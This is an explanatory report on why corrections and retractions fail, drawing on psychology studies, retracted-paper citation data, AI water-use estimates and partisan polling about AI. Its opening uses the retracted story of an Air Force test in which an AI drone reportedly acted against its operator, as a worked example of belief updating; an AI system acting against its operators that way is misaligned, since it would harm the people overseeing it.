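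The drone story can illustrate the argument, with invented numbers. Suppose two people would each have put the chance that the Air Force ran such a test at 5 per cent before hearing the story. They then read Hamilton's account, which they consider 40 times more likely if the test happened than if it did not. Both think the Air Force would deny the test 90 per cent of the time if it had not happened. If it had happened, the trusting reader thinks the Air Force would deny it 5 per cent of the time, and the distrustful reader thinks 60 per cent.

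| Stage | Calculation | Odds that the test happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the story | – | 5 to 95 | 5% |
| After Hamilton's account | 5 × 40 | 200 to 95 | about 68% |
| After the denial, trusting hearer | 200 × 5/90 | 11 to 95 | about 10% |
| After the denial, distrustful hearer | 200 × 60/90 | 133 to 95 | about 58% |

Psychologists would say that both hearers show continued influence, because both end up more confident than someone who never heard the story, whose confidence is 5 per cent. Even the trusting hearer is twice as confident as that, without having made a mistake.

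The denial would have to be as strong as the original report to return a hearer to exactly 5 per cent, which means 40 times likelier if the test never happened than if it did. The hearer would have to believe that the Air Force would deny a real test only about 2 per cent of the time. Few people have that much confidence in any institution, so a denial from a trustworthy body will usually leave a careful reasoner believing the claim a little more than before they heard the report.

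If a hearer accepts Hamilton's own statement that he misspoke, his account is no longer evidence that the test happened. The factor of 40 drops to about 1, and the hearer's estimate of the probability goes back to 5 per cent, regardless of how often they think the Air Force tells the truth.

This shows that continued influence can be rational, but the evidence that people reason as the model does is mixed. In *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, 101 participants read four short news reports and estimated how likely reliable and unreliable sources would be to make mistaken statements. The researchers entered the group's average estimates into the model, which predicted that belief would stay above its starting level after a retraction. Participants seemed to rely on the claim too much when they rated their agreement with inferences from the reports, which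 is the usual continued influence effect. But they seemed to rely on it too little when asked directly how likely it was, giving figures lower than the model predicted and even lower than its estimate of their starting belief.

Participants also lowered their opinion of the sources after a contradiction, as the model predicted. When one person made a claim and another retracted it, the person who retracted it should have lost more credibility under the model, but on average participants treated the two about equally.

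Sanna and colleagues built a separate model for each participant from that person's own estimates. The models' predictions correlated with what people said they believed (r = 0.51). After the correction, the average belief was close to the average prediction, whether the accused politician came from the participant's own party or the other one. In this study, the models predicted that beliefs would return to their starting level, and the beliefs did. A Bayesian account can predict either continued influence or none, depending on what people assume about the sources. Because such an account is easy to fit to a result afterwards, the informative tests measure people's assumptions first and then check whether their beliefs follow from them.

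Thorson found that people who fully accepted a correction still thought less of the person it cleared. Neither distrust nor Bayesian reasoning explains this, so at least some continued influence needs another explanation.

### How the explanations fit together

The accounts conflict only if each is supposed to explain everything. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* treats gaps in people's mental pictures and failures of memory as complementary explanations, and this also fits the newer experiments best. If someone only partly revises their picture of an event, the old version can come back to mind later, and is more likely to if they forget the correction.

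Which explanation matters most probably depends on when researchers measure the claim's influence and what they ask. Within an hour of the correction, incomplete revision, disbelief and deliberate use of the claim all seem more important than forgetting. After a month, forgetting is the main reason corrected beliefs return. For attitudes towards people, the inference account has the most support, because attitudes can persist even when people remember and believe the correction. Researchers have not established how much each explanation contributes, since few experiments measure memory, trust and inference in the same people.

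A missing explanation probably matters less for the drone story than for the warehouse fire, because the drone story didn't explain some other event that people were trying to understand. It seems more likely that people forgot the denial, doubted it, or kept a general conclusion about military AI. Those who forgot the denial need to hear it again, and those who doubt it need a reason to trust the Air Force, but neither would necessarily change the general conclusion.

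## Why do retractions so often fail to catch up with the claim?

Outside the laboratory, many people who hear a claim never learn that its source withdrew it. The best evidence comes from scientific publishing, because journals date their retractions and databases record later citations. Most of that evidence concerns biomedical research, not AI.

### Citations and attention after a retraction

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They collected sentences in open-access articles that cited these papers, counting only citations from after the calendar year of the retraction to give authors time to learn of it. They looked in or near each sentence for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn", or for a reference to the retraction notice, and checked the matches by hand. Only 722 of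 the 13,252 sentences (5.4 per cent) acknowledged the retraction.

The other authors may not all have been misled. Some may have known about the retraction and not mentioned it. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism, and a plagiarised finding can be true. But authors cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles before and after the retraction, which suggests that most kept using them for the same purposes.

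Citations usually fall after a retraction. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier analysis that compared equal periods before and after retraction for 250 biomedical papers, and 240 received fewer citations afterwards. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* seems more discouraging, because about 30 per cent of the 792 papers it covers gained more citations after retraction than before. However, a paper retracted within months of publication has had little time to collect citations beforehand.

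A retracted finding can also spread through papers that never cite it. In a case study that Hsiao and Schneider describe, researchers traced one retracted paper through 35 later articles that described its methods or results, and then through 161 articles that cited those. Twenty-three of the 161 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it, so checking their reference lists would not have revealed the problem. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) similarly finds that retracted papers do more of their harm through indirect citations than through direct ones.

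News coverage and social media move faster than academic citations. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, compared online mentions of 3,851 retracted papers with those of 19,255 similar papers from the same journals. The retracted papers attracted more attention after publication, both in the news and on social media. Discussion had mostly ended by the time the journals retracted them, and 93.6 per cent of the papers had no mentions in the month before retraction. Excluding posts about the retractions themselves, mentions declined no faster after retraction than before.

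Peng and colleagues conclude that retraction does not effectively reduce attention to flawed papers. That is true, but partly because little attention was left to reduce. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that over half of the retracted papers it covered had no recorded mentions in the news or on social media.

Public belief depends less on how much discussion a retraction gets than on whether the people who read about the paper when it was new also read about the retraction. Peng and colleagues found that the retractions they studied prompted a burst of discussion, but they counted posts, not readers, so their results don't show how much the two audiences overlapped.

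### How a claim outruns its retraction

*The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, 2020) uses a computer model to test whether retractions could fail even if everyone who heard them believed them. Each simulated person is neutral, believes the false claim, or has heard the retraction and accepts it. In each round, the program picks a person at random and pairs them with one of their contacts. A believer always passes the claim to a neutral person, and someone who knows about the retraction always passes it to a believer. But nothing happens when someone who knows about the retraction meets a neutral person, because people rarely bother to debunk a claim the other person has never heard.

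This last rule gives the claim a large advantage. Suppose that 100 people all know each other, and that one believes the claim, one knows about the retraction and 98 are neutral. The claim can spread in 98 of the possible pairings, but the retraction can spread in only one, when the believer meets the person who knows about it. More generally, if a group of N people contains n neutral people, f believers and r people who know about the retraction, the chances in each round are:

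P(claim spreads) = 2fn / N(N − 1)

P(retraction spreads) = 2fr / N(N − 1)

The claim is therefore n/r times as likely to spread as the retraction. In the example, the claim has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading in each round, compared with 0.02 per cent for the retraction.

In the model, the retraction eventually reaches every believer if people never stop sharing what they know. In groups of 1,000, about 90 per cent of people held the false belief at the peak, on average, but nobody did by the end. If people share only recent news, however, some believers never meet anyone still talking about the retraction, and they keep the false belief indefinitely. Nobody in the model is forgetful, biased or distrustful, so false beliefs can persist without the psychological causes that explain why people use claims they know have been withdrawn.

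Delaying a retraction sometimes made it more effective. Suppose the first person to learn of the retraction talks about it for 200 rounds. If 5 of the 100 people believed the claim throughout, this person would correct an average of 0.2 of them (200 × 2 × 5 / 9,900). If 90 believed it, the average would be about 3.6, and those people would go on to correct others.

This isn't a reason for an institution to wait. In the model, a retraction removes a false belief completely, and nobody acts on the belief in the meantime. Real people act on their beliefs, and a corrected claim usually keeps some influence, so exposing more people to it does more harm than it does in the model. Delay also weakened corrections in Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis.

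Under the model, widely known claims should be easier to retract, because more people have a reason to pass the retraction on. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, tested this on 5,256 retracted papers. They matched each one with papers from the same journal, year and field that had the same number of citations before the retraction, then compared citations over the next five years. The most highly cited papers lost the most citations. The pattern was weaker in percentage terms, and papers with 9 to 30 earlier citations did not differ detectably from those with more than 30. Highly cited papers also received more online attention around the time they were retracted.

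These results support the prediction about well-known findings, but not the idea that delay helps. The time between publication and retraction had no significant effect on how much attention the retraction received. Memon and colleagues couldn't distinguish citations that relied on a paper from citations that mentioned its retraction. If authors often cite famous papers as examples of bad science, reliance on those papers fell more than the measured drop.

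In the model, retractions also worked better when they came from the person who had started the claim, because they could follow the same route through the network. Corrections from the original source did better in Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis too, where reach played no part, so the original source may be better both at reaching people and at persuading them. When the model's population was split into two groups with very few links between them, a retraction left more people with the false belief if it began in the group where the claim had not started.

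### The MMR vaccine and autism

The most famous retracted paper in medicine seems at first to contradict the finding that well-known claims are easier to retract. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a study of 12 children by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, which suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Most of the authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Large studies have found no link, but many people still believe there is one.

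Researchers who cited the Wakefield paper did eventually acknowledge its retraction in most cases. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 38 per cent of the works citing the paper between 2005 and 2010 noted the partial retraction. Between 2011 and 2018, 72 per cent noted either the partial or the full retraction, and in 2018 alone, 54 out of 61 did. These figures are far above Hsiao and Schneider's 5.4 per cent.

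Most people never read the paper. They heard about the supposed link between vaccines and autism from news reports, campaigners and other parents, and some parents first noticed signs of autism soon after their child was vaccinated. Retracting the paper did not remove any of these reasons for believing in a link.

Since November 2025, Americans have also had an official reason to believe that vaccines are linked to autism. A page on the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, had long stated that studies show no such link. National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025) reported that the agency had rewritten the page, to the surprise of its own scientists. In July 2026, the page called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds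 that studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism (Pezzulo, 2026, *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*). The agency revised the page that month but kept this description (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*).

No study can rule out every possible effect, however small, so the CDC's new standard would make almost any statement of safety "not evidence-based". *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August that government research under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had yet to find new evidence of a link between vaccines and autism. President Trump had nevertheless blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism and ordered changes to them.

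So an institution can undo its own authoritative correction. The reversal also makes the retraction's long-term effect harder to measure, because a survey that found increased belief in a link today couldn't separate the influence of the 1998 paper from that of the CDC and the president.

### Two withdrawn papers about AI

In late 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a paper claiming that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44 per cent more materials. Prominent economists praised it, and major newspapers covered it. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for it to be withdrawn. Later that year, the university's business school, MIT Sloan, took down a working paper that attributed about 80 per cent of ransomware attacks to criminals using AI. Security researchers had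 objected that the figure was implausible.

It is uncertain how much people still rely on either paper. Both were working papers, so the findings about journal retractions apply to them only by analogy. Counting citations would not settle this, because people also cite withdrawn papers as examples of bad research. Someone would have to read the citations, as Hsiao and Schneider did. Even that would miss people who repeat the 44 or 80 per cent figure without knowing its source.

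Neither withdrawal shows that the opposite of the original claim is true. AI may well speed up scientific discovery, and criminals do use it, but anyone who believes either claim now needs other evidence.

### A bottle of water per prompt

A claim about AI's water use has spread much further. In 2023 Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and his colleagues estimated that 10 to 50 responses from the language model GPT-3 would together use about a 500 ml bottle of water. In September 2024, Verma and Tan's *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, in the *Washington Post*, reported Ren's calculation of the water the newer GPT-4 would need to write a 100-word email in an average American data centre. *Fortune* repeated the result as 519 ml.

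Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, sets out how the calculation works. Andy Masley is an independent writer who has campaigned against exaggerated claims about AI's water use. The method multiplies the energy needed for a response by the water used per unit of energy, both to cool the data centre and to generate its electricity. Using the US averages from Ren's original paper, cooling takes about 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour, and generating the electricity takes 3.14 litres. The *Post*'s figure assumed that GPT-4 needed 0.14 kilowatt-hours to write the email:

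0.14 × (0.55 + 3.14) ≈ 0.52 litres

Less than 80 ml of this was used at the data centre. Most of the rest was used at power stations, including water that evaporated from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Even if the total had been right, readers who thought the data centre itself used a bottle of water would have been badly wrong.

The total was about 30 times higher than for GPT-3 because Ren had raised the energy estimate from 4 watt-hours to 140. Ren did not publish his reasoning, but Masley has tried to reconstruct it from an interview and a later paper. Masley thinks Ren started with a smaller model and scaled up its energy use in proportion to the rumoured size of GPT-4. That would be a mistake if, as the same rumours suggested, GPT-4 used only a fraction of its parameters for each word. He also argues that the starting figure came from inefficient test equipment, and concludes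 that the final estimate was roughly 50 to 250 times too high.

Ren gave a different reason for abandoning the figure, telling Knowable Magazine that it was outdated because AI models had become more efficient. That would mean the estimate was reasonable in 2024, whereas Masley argues that it was wrong from the start. Masley's reconstruction fits Ren's number closely, though it depends on guesses about an unpublished method and a secret design. He also reports that other estimates for similar requests never exceeded 3 or 4 watt-hours, so the figure was probably much too high even when the *Post* published it. Both accounts imply that it is not accurate for today's chatbots.

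Masley discussed the figure again in July 2026 with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026). He said that Ren no longer agreed with the figure and that current models probably use about thirty times less water per prompt, but that the statistic "has stuck".

Masley's list of outlets that repeated the claim includes the fact-checking site Snopes in January 2025 and *Newsweek* in February 2026. The list shows how widely the claim spread, but it is weaker evidence that a correction failed, because most or all of the examples seem to predate Ren's public change of position. As with the drone story, only a survey could show whether the belief persists.

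This correction will probably still spread poorly. Ren produced the estimate, but the *Post* brought it to most of its audience, and a statement from Ren in another magazine will not reach all of the same readers. A copy of the article on the website Reader Supported News has no note about his later view.

The claim also changed as it spread. The *Post*'s figure was for a 100-word email, but many later versions apply it to any prompt. Indiana University's *The Real Water Cost of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated leaflet, gives the email figure but also attributes a bottle of water to "a single conversation with ChatGPT". Someone who remembers that version might not realise that a correction about emails applies to it.

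### A thousandfold error and what survived it

The journalist Karen Hao corrected a separate water claim in her book *Empire of AI*. She had written that a data centre Google proposed for Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. After Masley questioned the number, Hao found that a government document had labelled cubic metres as litres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the error understated residents' water use by a factor of 1,000.

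Hao (2025) published the corrected calculation on her website in December. Google's environmental report allowed for up to 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. The roughly 88,000 residents had used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019, so the data centre could have used about 1.05 times as much water as all of them, not a thousand times as much. Some critics objected that 169 litres a second was a maximum and that actual use would probably have been lower. Hao kept the figure because nobody could know how much lower it would be for a data centre that did not yet exist, and she wrote that the data centre "could use" this amount.

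She also corrected a sentence about AI's global water use, changing "consume" to "use". Consumed water mostly evaporates, while water use also includes water that data centres and power stations take and later return. She explained the cause of the main error and supplied replacement text for future printings, but her correction can't change copies that people already own.

The local concern was still serious after the Chilean figure was corrected by a factor of 1,000. One facility could have needed slightly more water than a town, in a country that had been in drought for nearly 15 years. WIRED (2025) reports that Google halted the project after a court told it to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer.

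Data centres use a much smaller share of water nationally. According to Knowable Magazine, cooling US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, less than 1 per cent of the country's total consumption. Researchers at Cornell University predict that data centres could consume 731 to 1,125 billion litres a year by 2030, but that range isn't directly comparable with the 2023 figure because it also includes water used to generate electricity. Fengqi You, who led the research, told WIRED that water use was not a nationwide crisis in the near term but would be a big problem in places already short of water.

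Ren (2026) continues to warn about those places. In *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*, a presentation to Vermont legislators, he pointed out that there is no "national reservoir". Data centres usually draw on local water systems, which must meet demand on the hottest days. For one planned data centre in Wisconsin, he estimated that peak demand would be 30 times the average. In Newton County, Georgia, a request for 6 million gallons a day for a new data centre exceeded what the county had available. Someone who learns that the bottle figure was wrong has good reason to stop worrying about the water used by a single prompt, but would be wrong to conclude that a data centre could not strain Newton County's supply.

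## Does group identity make people reject corrections?

People may reject a correction if accepting it would put them at odds with their friends. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, calls this identity-protective cognition, which means judging evidence in a way that keeps your beliefs in line with those of a group you belong to. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan (2017) argues that people are more likely to accept misinformation, and to resist its correction, when the misinformation affirms their identity. The experiments on this theory concern guns, vaccines, climate change and American politics. The evidence on AI is mostly from opinion polls, which can show that the political parties disagree but not why.

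### Why a false belief can pay

One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can have a large effect on how that person's friends and colleagues treat them. Kahan concludes that holding the group's belief can be in someone's interest even when the belief is false. In rough terms, it pays when

s > p × h

where s is what the person would lose by disagreeing with the group, h is the harm they would suffer if society got the question wrong, and p is the chance that their own opinion decides what society does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm is worth $1 million to them and the chance is one in ten million. Being right is then worth ten cents, and falling out with a single friend costs more than that. If everyone is in the same position, the whole society may get the question wrong, at great cost to all of them. Kahan doesn't suppose that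 people do this sum consciously.

People have more reason to be accurate when their own mistakes would hurt them. If the theory applies to AI, group identity should affect beliefs about whether AI threatens humanity more than beliefs about whether to trust a chatbot with one's own tax return.

Kahan also argued that if people use their reasoning to defend their group's position, those who reason best should be best at finding faults in unwelcome evidence. Kahan (2013) tested this with the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Some participants read that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and others read that sceptics do. They then judged whether the test was a good measure of open-mindedness. Those who had scored highest on it were the most likely to judge it according to their politics.

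### Skin cream and gun control

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) describes the best-known test of the theory, an experiment with 1,111 American adults. It was first released as a working paper and appeared in a journal in 2017. Participants took a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. They then saw the results of an invented study and said which conclusion the results supported.

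All participants saw the same numbers. Some were told that the numbers came from a study testing a skin cream on patients with a rash. Others were told that they came from a study comparing crime in cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public with crime in cities that had not.

| | Rash got better, or crime fell | Rash got worse, or crime rose | Share that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
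| Used the cream, or banned handguns | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not | 107 | 21 | 84% |

More patients used the cream than did not, so the right comparison is between the proportions who got better. These were about 75 per cent of those who used the cream and 84 per cent of those who didn't, so patients did worse with it. Someone who looked only at the largest number in the table, 223, could wrongly conclude that the cream worked. In another version the researchers swapped the column headings, so that the same numbers meant that the cream worked. They did the same with the handgun bans, making four versions in all.

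With the skin cream, more numerate participants were more likely to get the right answer. With the handgun bans, answers were less accurate overall and split along political lines. Liberal Democrats did better when the right answer was that bans reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it was that bans increased crime. The split was wider among the most numerate partisans, who were about 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, compared with about 25 points for the least numerate.

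Kahan and colleagues took this as evidence against what they call the science comprehension thesis, the idea that people disagree about risks because they don't understand the science. If they are right, an official who corrects a claim about AI by publishing more data might widen the disagreement, at least after the subject has become partisan.

### Does skill really make it worse?

The finding about numeracy is the weakest part of the theory. Only about 280 people read each version of the table, and fewer still were both highly numerate and strongly partisan, so the original estimate was bound to be imprecise.

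In 2021 Persson and colleagues published a larger repeat of the experiment. They chose their method of analysis in advance, so they could not look at the data and then pick whichever method gave the most interesting answer. They did not find good evidence for motivated numeracy. Participants tended to give answers that suited their ideology, but this mostly did not depend on how numerate they were. In 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand studied a large sample recruited to be representative of the US population and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

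Another objection is that the experiment may not show motivated reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in 2020 that most such experiments can't separate the influence of a person's group from that of their prior beliefs. Democrats and Republicans start with different expectations about gun control, so they should react differently to the same study.

Suppose that two people both think studies of handgun bans reach the right conclusion 80 per cent of the time. One is 90 per cent sure that bans reduce crime, and the other is 90 per cent sure that they increase it. Both read a study which concludes that bans increase crime. By Bayes' rule, the first person should still be about 69 per cent sure that bans reduce crime:

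(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

So the first person should conclude that the study is probably wrong, and the second should be about 97 per cent sure that it is right. A researcher would see two people rating a study by whether it agreed with their politics, even though neither cares what their friends think.

Kahan has a partial answer, because participants in his experiment had to say what the numbers showed, not whether they believed them. Expectations shouldn't change what a table shows, but they can affect whether someone works out the proportions. A reader who expects bans to reduce crime finds 223 unsurprising and stops, while one who expects the opposite suspects a mistake and checks. Checking helps numerate people most, so this could produce the wider split among the numerate that Kahan and colleagues reported, even if nobody was protecting an identity.

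The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, since people often get their expectations from their group. The difference still matters for anyone issuing a correction. Strong enough evidence or a trusted source should change the mind of someone with a strong expectation, but someone protecting their standing in a group needs a way to accept the correction without appearing to change sides.

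It seems well established that people tend to interpret evidence on partisan subjects in line with their politics. It is much less certain that good reasoners do this more than others, so institutions have little reason to leave detail out of a correction for fear of provoking their better-informed critics.

### How a subject becomes partisan

People accept most scientific claims without asking what their party thinks. Zhou and Shen (2025), in *Persistence of Misinformation*, treat corrections in general as messages that go against people's attitudes, but that description fits a dispute over gun control much better than a news story about a warehouse fire. Kahan's theory therefore needs to explain why only some subjects become tests of loyalty. Kahan says a subject can pick up "toxic social meanings" that tie each position on the facts to a particular kind of person.

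Kahan's favourite comparison is between the vaccines for hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV), two sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. US health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991, and states added it to their requirements for schoolchildren with little political argument. Most parents heard about it from their child's doctor. In 2006 regulators approved the first HPV vaccine, initially only for girls and women, and its manufacturer, Merck, lobbied state legislatures to require it for schoolgirls. Many parents first heard of it through news about a political fight over sex, daughters and government mandates. Kahan argues that the HPV vaccine could have been received as quietly as the hepatitis B vaccine if doctors and health agencies had introduced it in the same way.

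This is plausible, but it rests on two cases that also differed in other ways. Doctors gave the hepatitis B vaccine to babies and the HPV vaccine to girls of 11 or 12, whose parents were more likely to think about sex. The news media had also become more partisan between 1991 and 2006. And a vaccine introduced quietly can still become controversial later. In December 2025 the CDC stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn, after its advisers had argued over it in public.

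An experiment on the Zika virus provides better evidence, because the researchers controlled how people heard about the subject. Zika spreads mainly through mosquito bites and can cause birth defects. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues published the experiment in 2017 as *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*. Americans who read neutral information about the virus did not divide along cultural lines, but the emotional reactions of those who read a version linking Zika to global warming did. When the text linked Zika to illegal immigration instead, the side that was less worried in the global warming version was the more worried one.

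So the same virus can seem more alarming to either side, depending on which existing dispute it is linked to. But the experiment measured immediate reactions to a single text, so it can't show how long such a division would last. Readers on one side might also have been harder to persuade if an official had corrected a claim about Zika after they read one of these articles, but the experiment didn't test corrections.

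### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

For several years, many journalists and academics thought that corrections could make partisans believe a false claim more strongly. This idea, called the backfire effect, became popular after Nyhan and Reifler published *When Corrections Fail* in 2010.

In their first experiment, American students read a news article in which President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq might have passed weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. For some students, the article also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons before the US invasion in 2003. About two thirds of the conservatives who read this correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with about one third of the conservatives who did not read it. A later experiment found a similar effect for the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue.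 It found no such effect among conservatives as a whole for the weapons claim, which the researchers had reworded.

The chapter *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020) describes two habits that could explain such a result. People find evidence more convincing when it supports what they already think, and they come up with counterarguments when it doesn't. Someone who thinks of enough counterarguments might end up more confident than before.

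But each experiment had fewer than 200 students, and conservatives were a minority of them. The original question about Iraq was also odd, because it asked students whether they agreed that Iraq had the weapons but that Saddam Hussein "was able to hide or destroy" them before American forces arrived. A conservative could accept the correction that there were no stockpiles and still agree with this statement, since it offered an explanation for why nobody had found any.

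In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 political subjects in five experiments with more than 10,000 participants. They chose polarised subjects because backfire seemed most likely there, but none of the corrections reliably backfired. On average, people who read a correction moved towards the facts, including when it embarrassed a politician from their own party.

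Nyhan and Reifler joined the critics to test the question again. The four researchers showed Americans fact-checks of claims that Donald Trump had made during the 2016 presidential campaign. Trump's supporters became more accurate in their beliefs, but their opinion of Trump did not change. In 2021 Nyhan wrote that political misperceptions last because the benefits of a correction fade and politicians and the media keep repeating the claim, not because of the backfire effect.

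The result about Trump fits the experiments by Sanna and colleagues and by Thorson on false accusations. Partisans seem more willing to give up a factual belief than to change their opinion of a person.

Backfire may still happen to some people on some subjects, but it is too rare or too small to be a good reason for withholding a correction. Evidence still supports a weaker effect, including in Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis: corrections often reduce false beliefs less among people who don't want to hear them. This can widen a disagreement even without backfire. If a correction reduces belief in a false claim from 60 to 30 per cent in one party and from 60 to 50 per cent in the other, both parties are better informed, but a 20-point gap has opened between them. A journalist who saw only the gap might conclude that the correction had failed.

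### Has AI become an identity issue?

Until recently, polls suggested that concern about AI hadn't split along party lines. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025 in which 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result from a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey that October, in which 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society.

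However, the parties' levels of concern were crossing over at the time. In the same Pew series, 59 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, against 46 per cent of Democrats. Republican concern then fell while Democratic concern rose. The national figure barely moved, so it did not show this change. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) puts it at 52 per cent in 2023, 50 in 2025 and 52 again in June 2026.

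By September 2026 large partisan gaps had appeared in views of AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. In a poll a few days later by the polling centre AP-NORC, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

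| Date of survey | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | Eom and colleagues |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | Labow |

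The table can't show exactly how fast the gap grew, because each row uses a different question. Better evidence comes from a question that YouGov asked in both 2023 and 2026, although it compares liberals with conservatives instead of Democrats with Republicans. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44. The 17-point gap in 2026 came entirely from liberals becoming more worried, not from conservatives turning against the warnings.

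### Liking a company and fearing the technology

Opinions of AI companies split by party earlier and more unevenly. In the Harris Poll's annual ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. Axios reported that the gap was 12 points by May 2026. For Anthropic it was only 1 point, even though the company had been in a public dispute with the Trump administration for part of the year over military and surveillance uses of its models. So people don't judge every AI company along the same party lines.

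People's opinion of an AI company is also a poor guide to how dangerous they think AI is. A Republican might admire OpenAI as an American success and still fear what it is building. Someone else might dislike the company because of its chief executive's politics and think the talk of catastrophe is marketing. After the September polls, it is hard to maintain that the parties disagree about companies but not about risk, though that was a reasonable conclusion in the autumn of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

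*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compared Pew surveys from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026, when Trump was. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54 to 74 per cent, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 per cent. Much of this probably reflects who was in the White House. The share who lacked confidence in companies rose from 59 to 65 per cent among Democrats and fell from 60 to 53 per cent among Republicans.

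If the Trump administration announced that an earlier warning about AI had been mistaken, many Democrats would probably doubt it. Their doubt could come from ordinary distrust of the administration rather than from protecting an identity, and they might well believe the same announcement from a different administration.

### What the gaps can and cannot show

Some of the disagreement is about priorities more than facts. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. The parties differed more over limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. They already argued about those issues before AI, and AI may be becoming linked to them, much as the Zika texts linked a virus to global warming or immigration. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard,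 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether reducing that risk was worth falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters put particular weight on keeping the lead.

Voters also hadn't settled on which party to trust with AI, as they probably would have if it were a long-standing party issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put the Democrats ahead by 42 per cent to 29. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither to do a good job. When so many people reject both parties, the result is likely to depend on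 whether the poll offers that answer.

Who delivers a warning about AI may already affect how convincing people find it. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The difference might reflect an elite cue, a signal from a prominent figure that tells people which position their side holds, though conservatives may simply have doubted the motives of people selling AI. Respondents supported the policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

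Identity-protective cognition would produce a partisan gap, but so could differences in age and news sources between Democrats and Republicans, or ordinary distrust of an administration that has embraced AI. Opinion polls can't tell these explanations apart. To do that, researchers would need to measure whether people believe a claim about AI, then show them the same correction, attributed at random to officials from either party.

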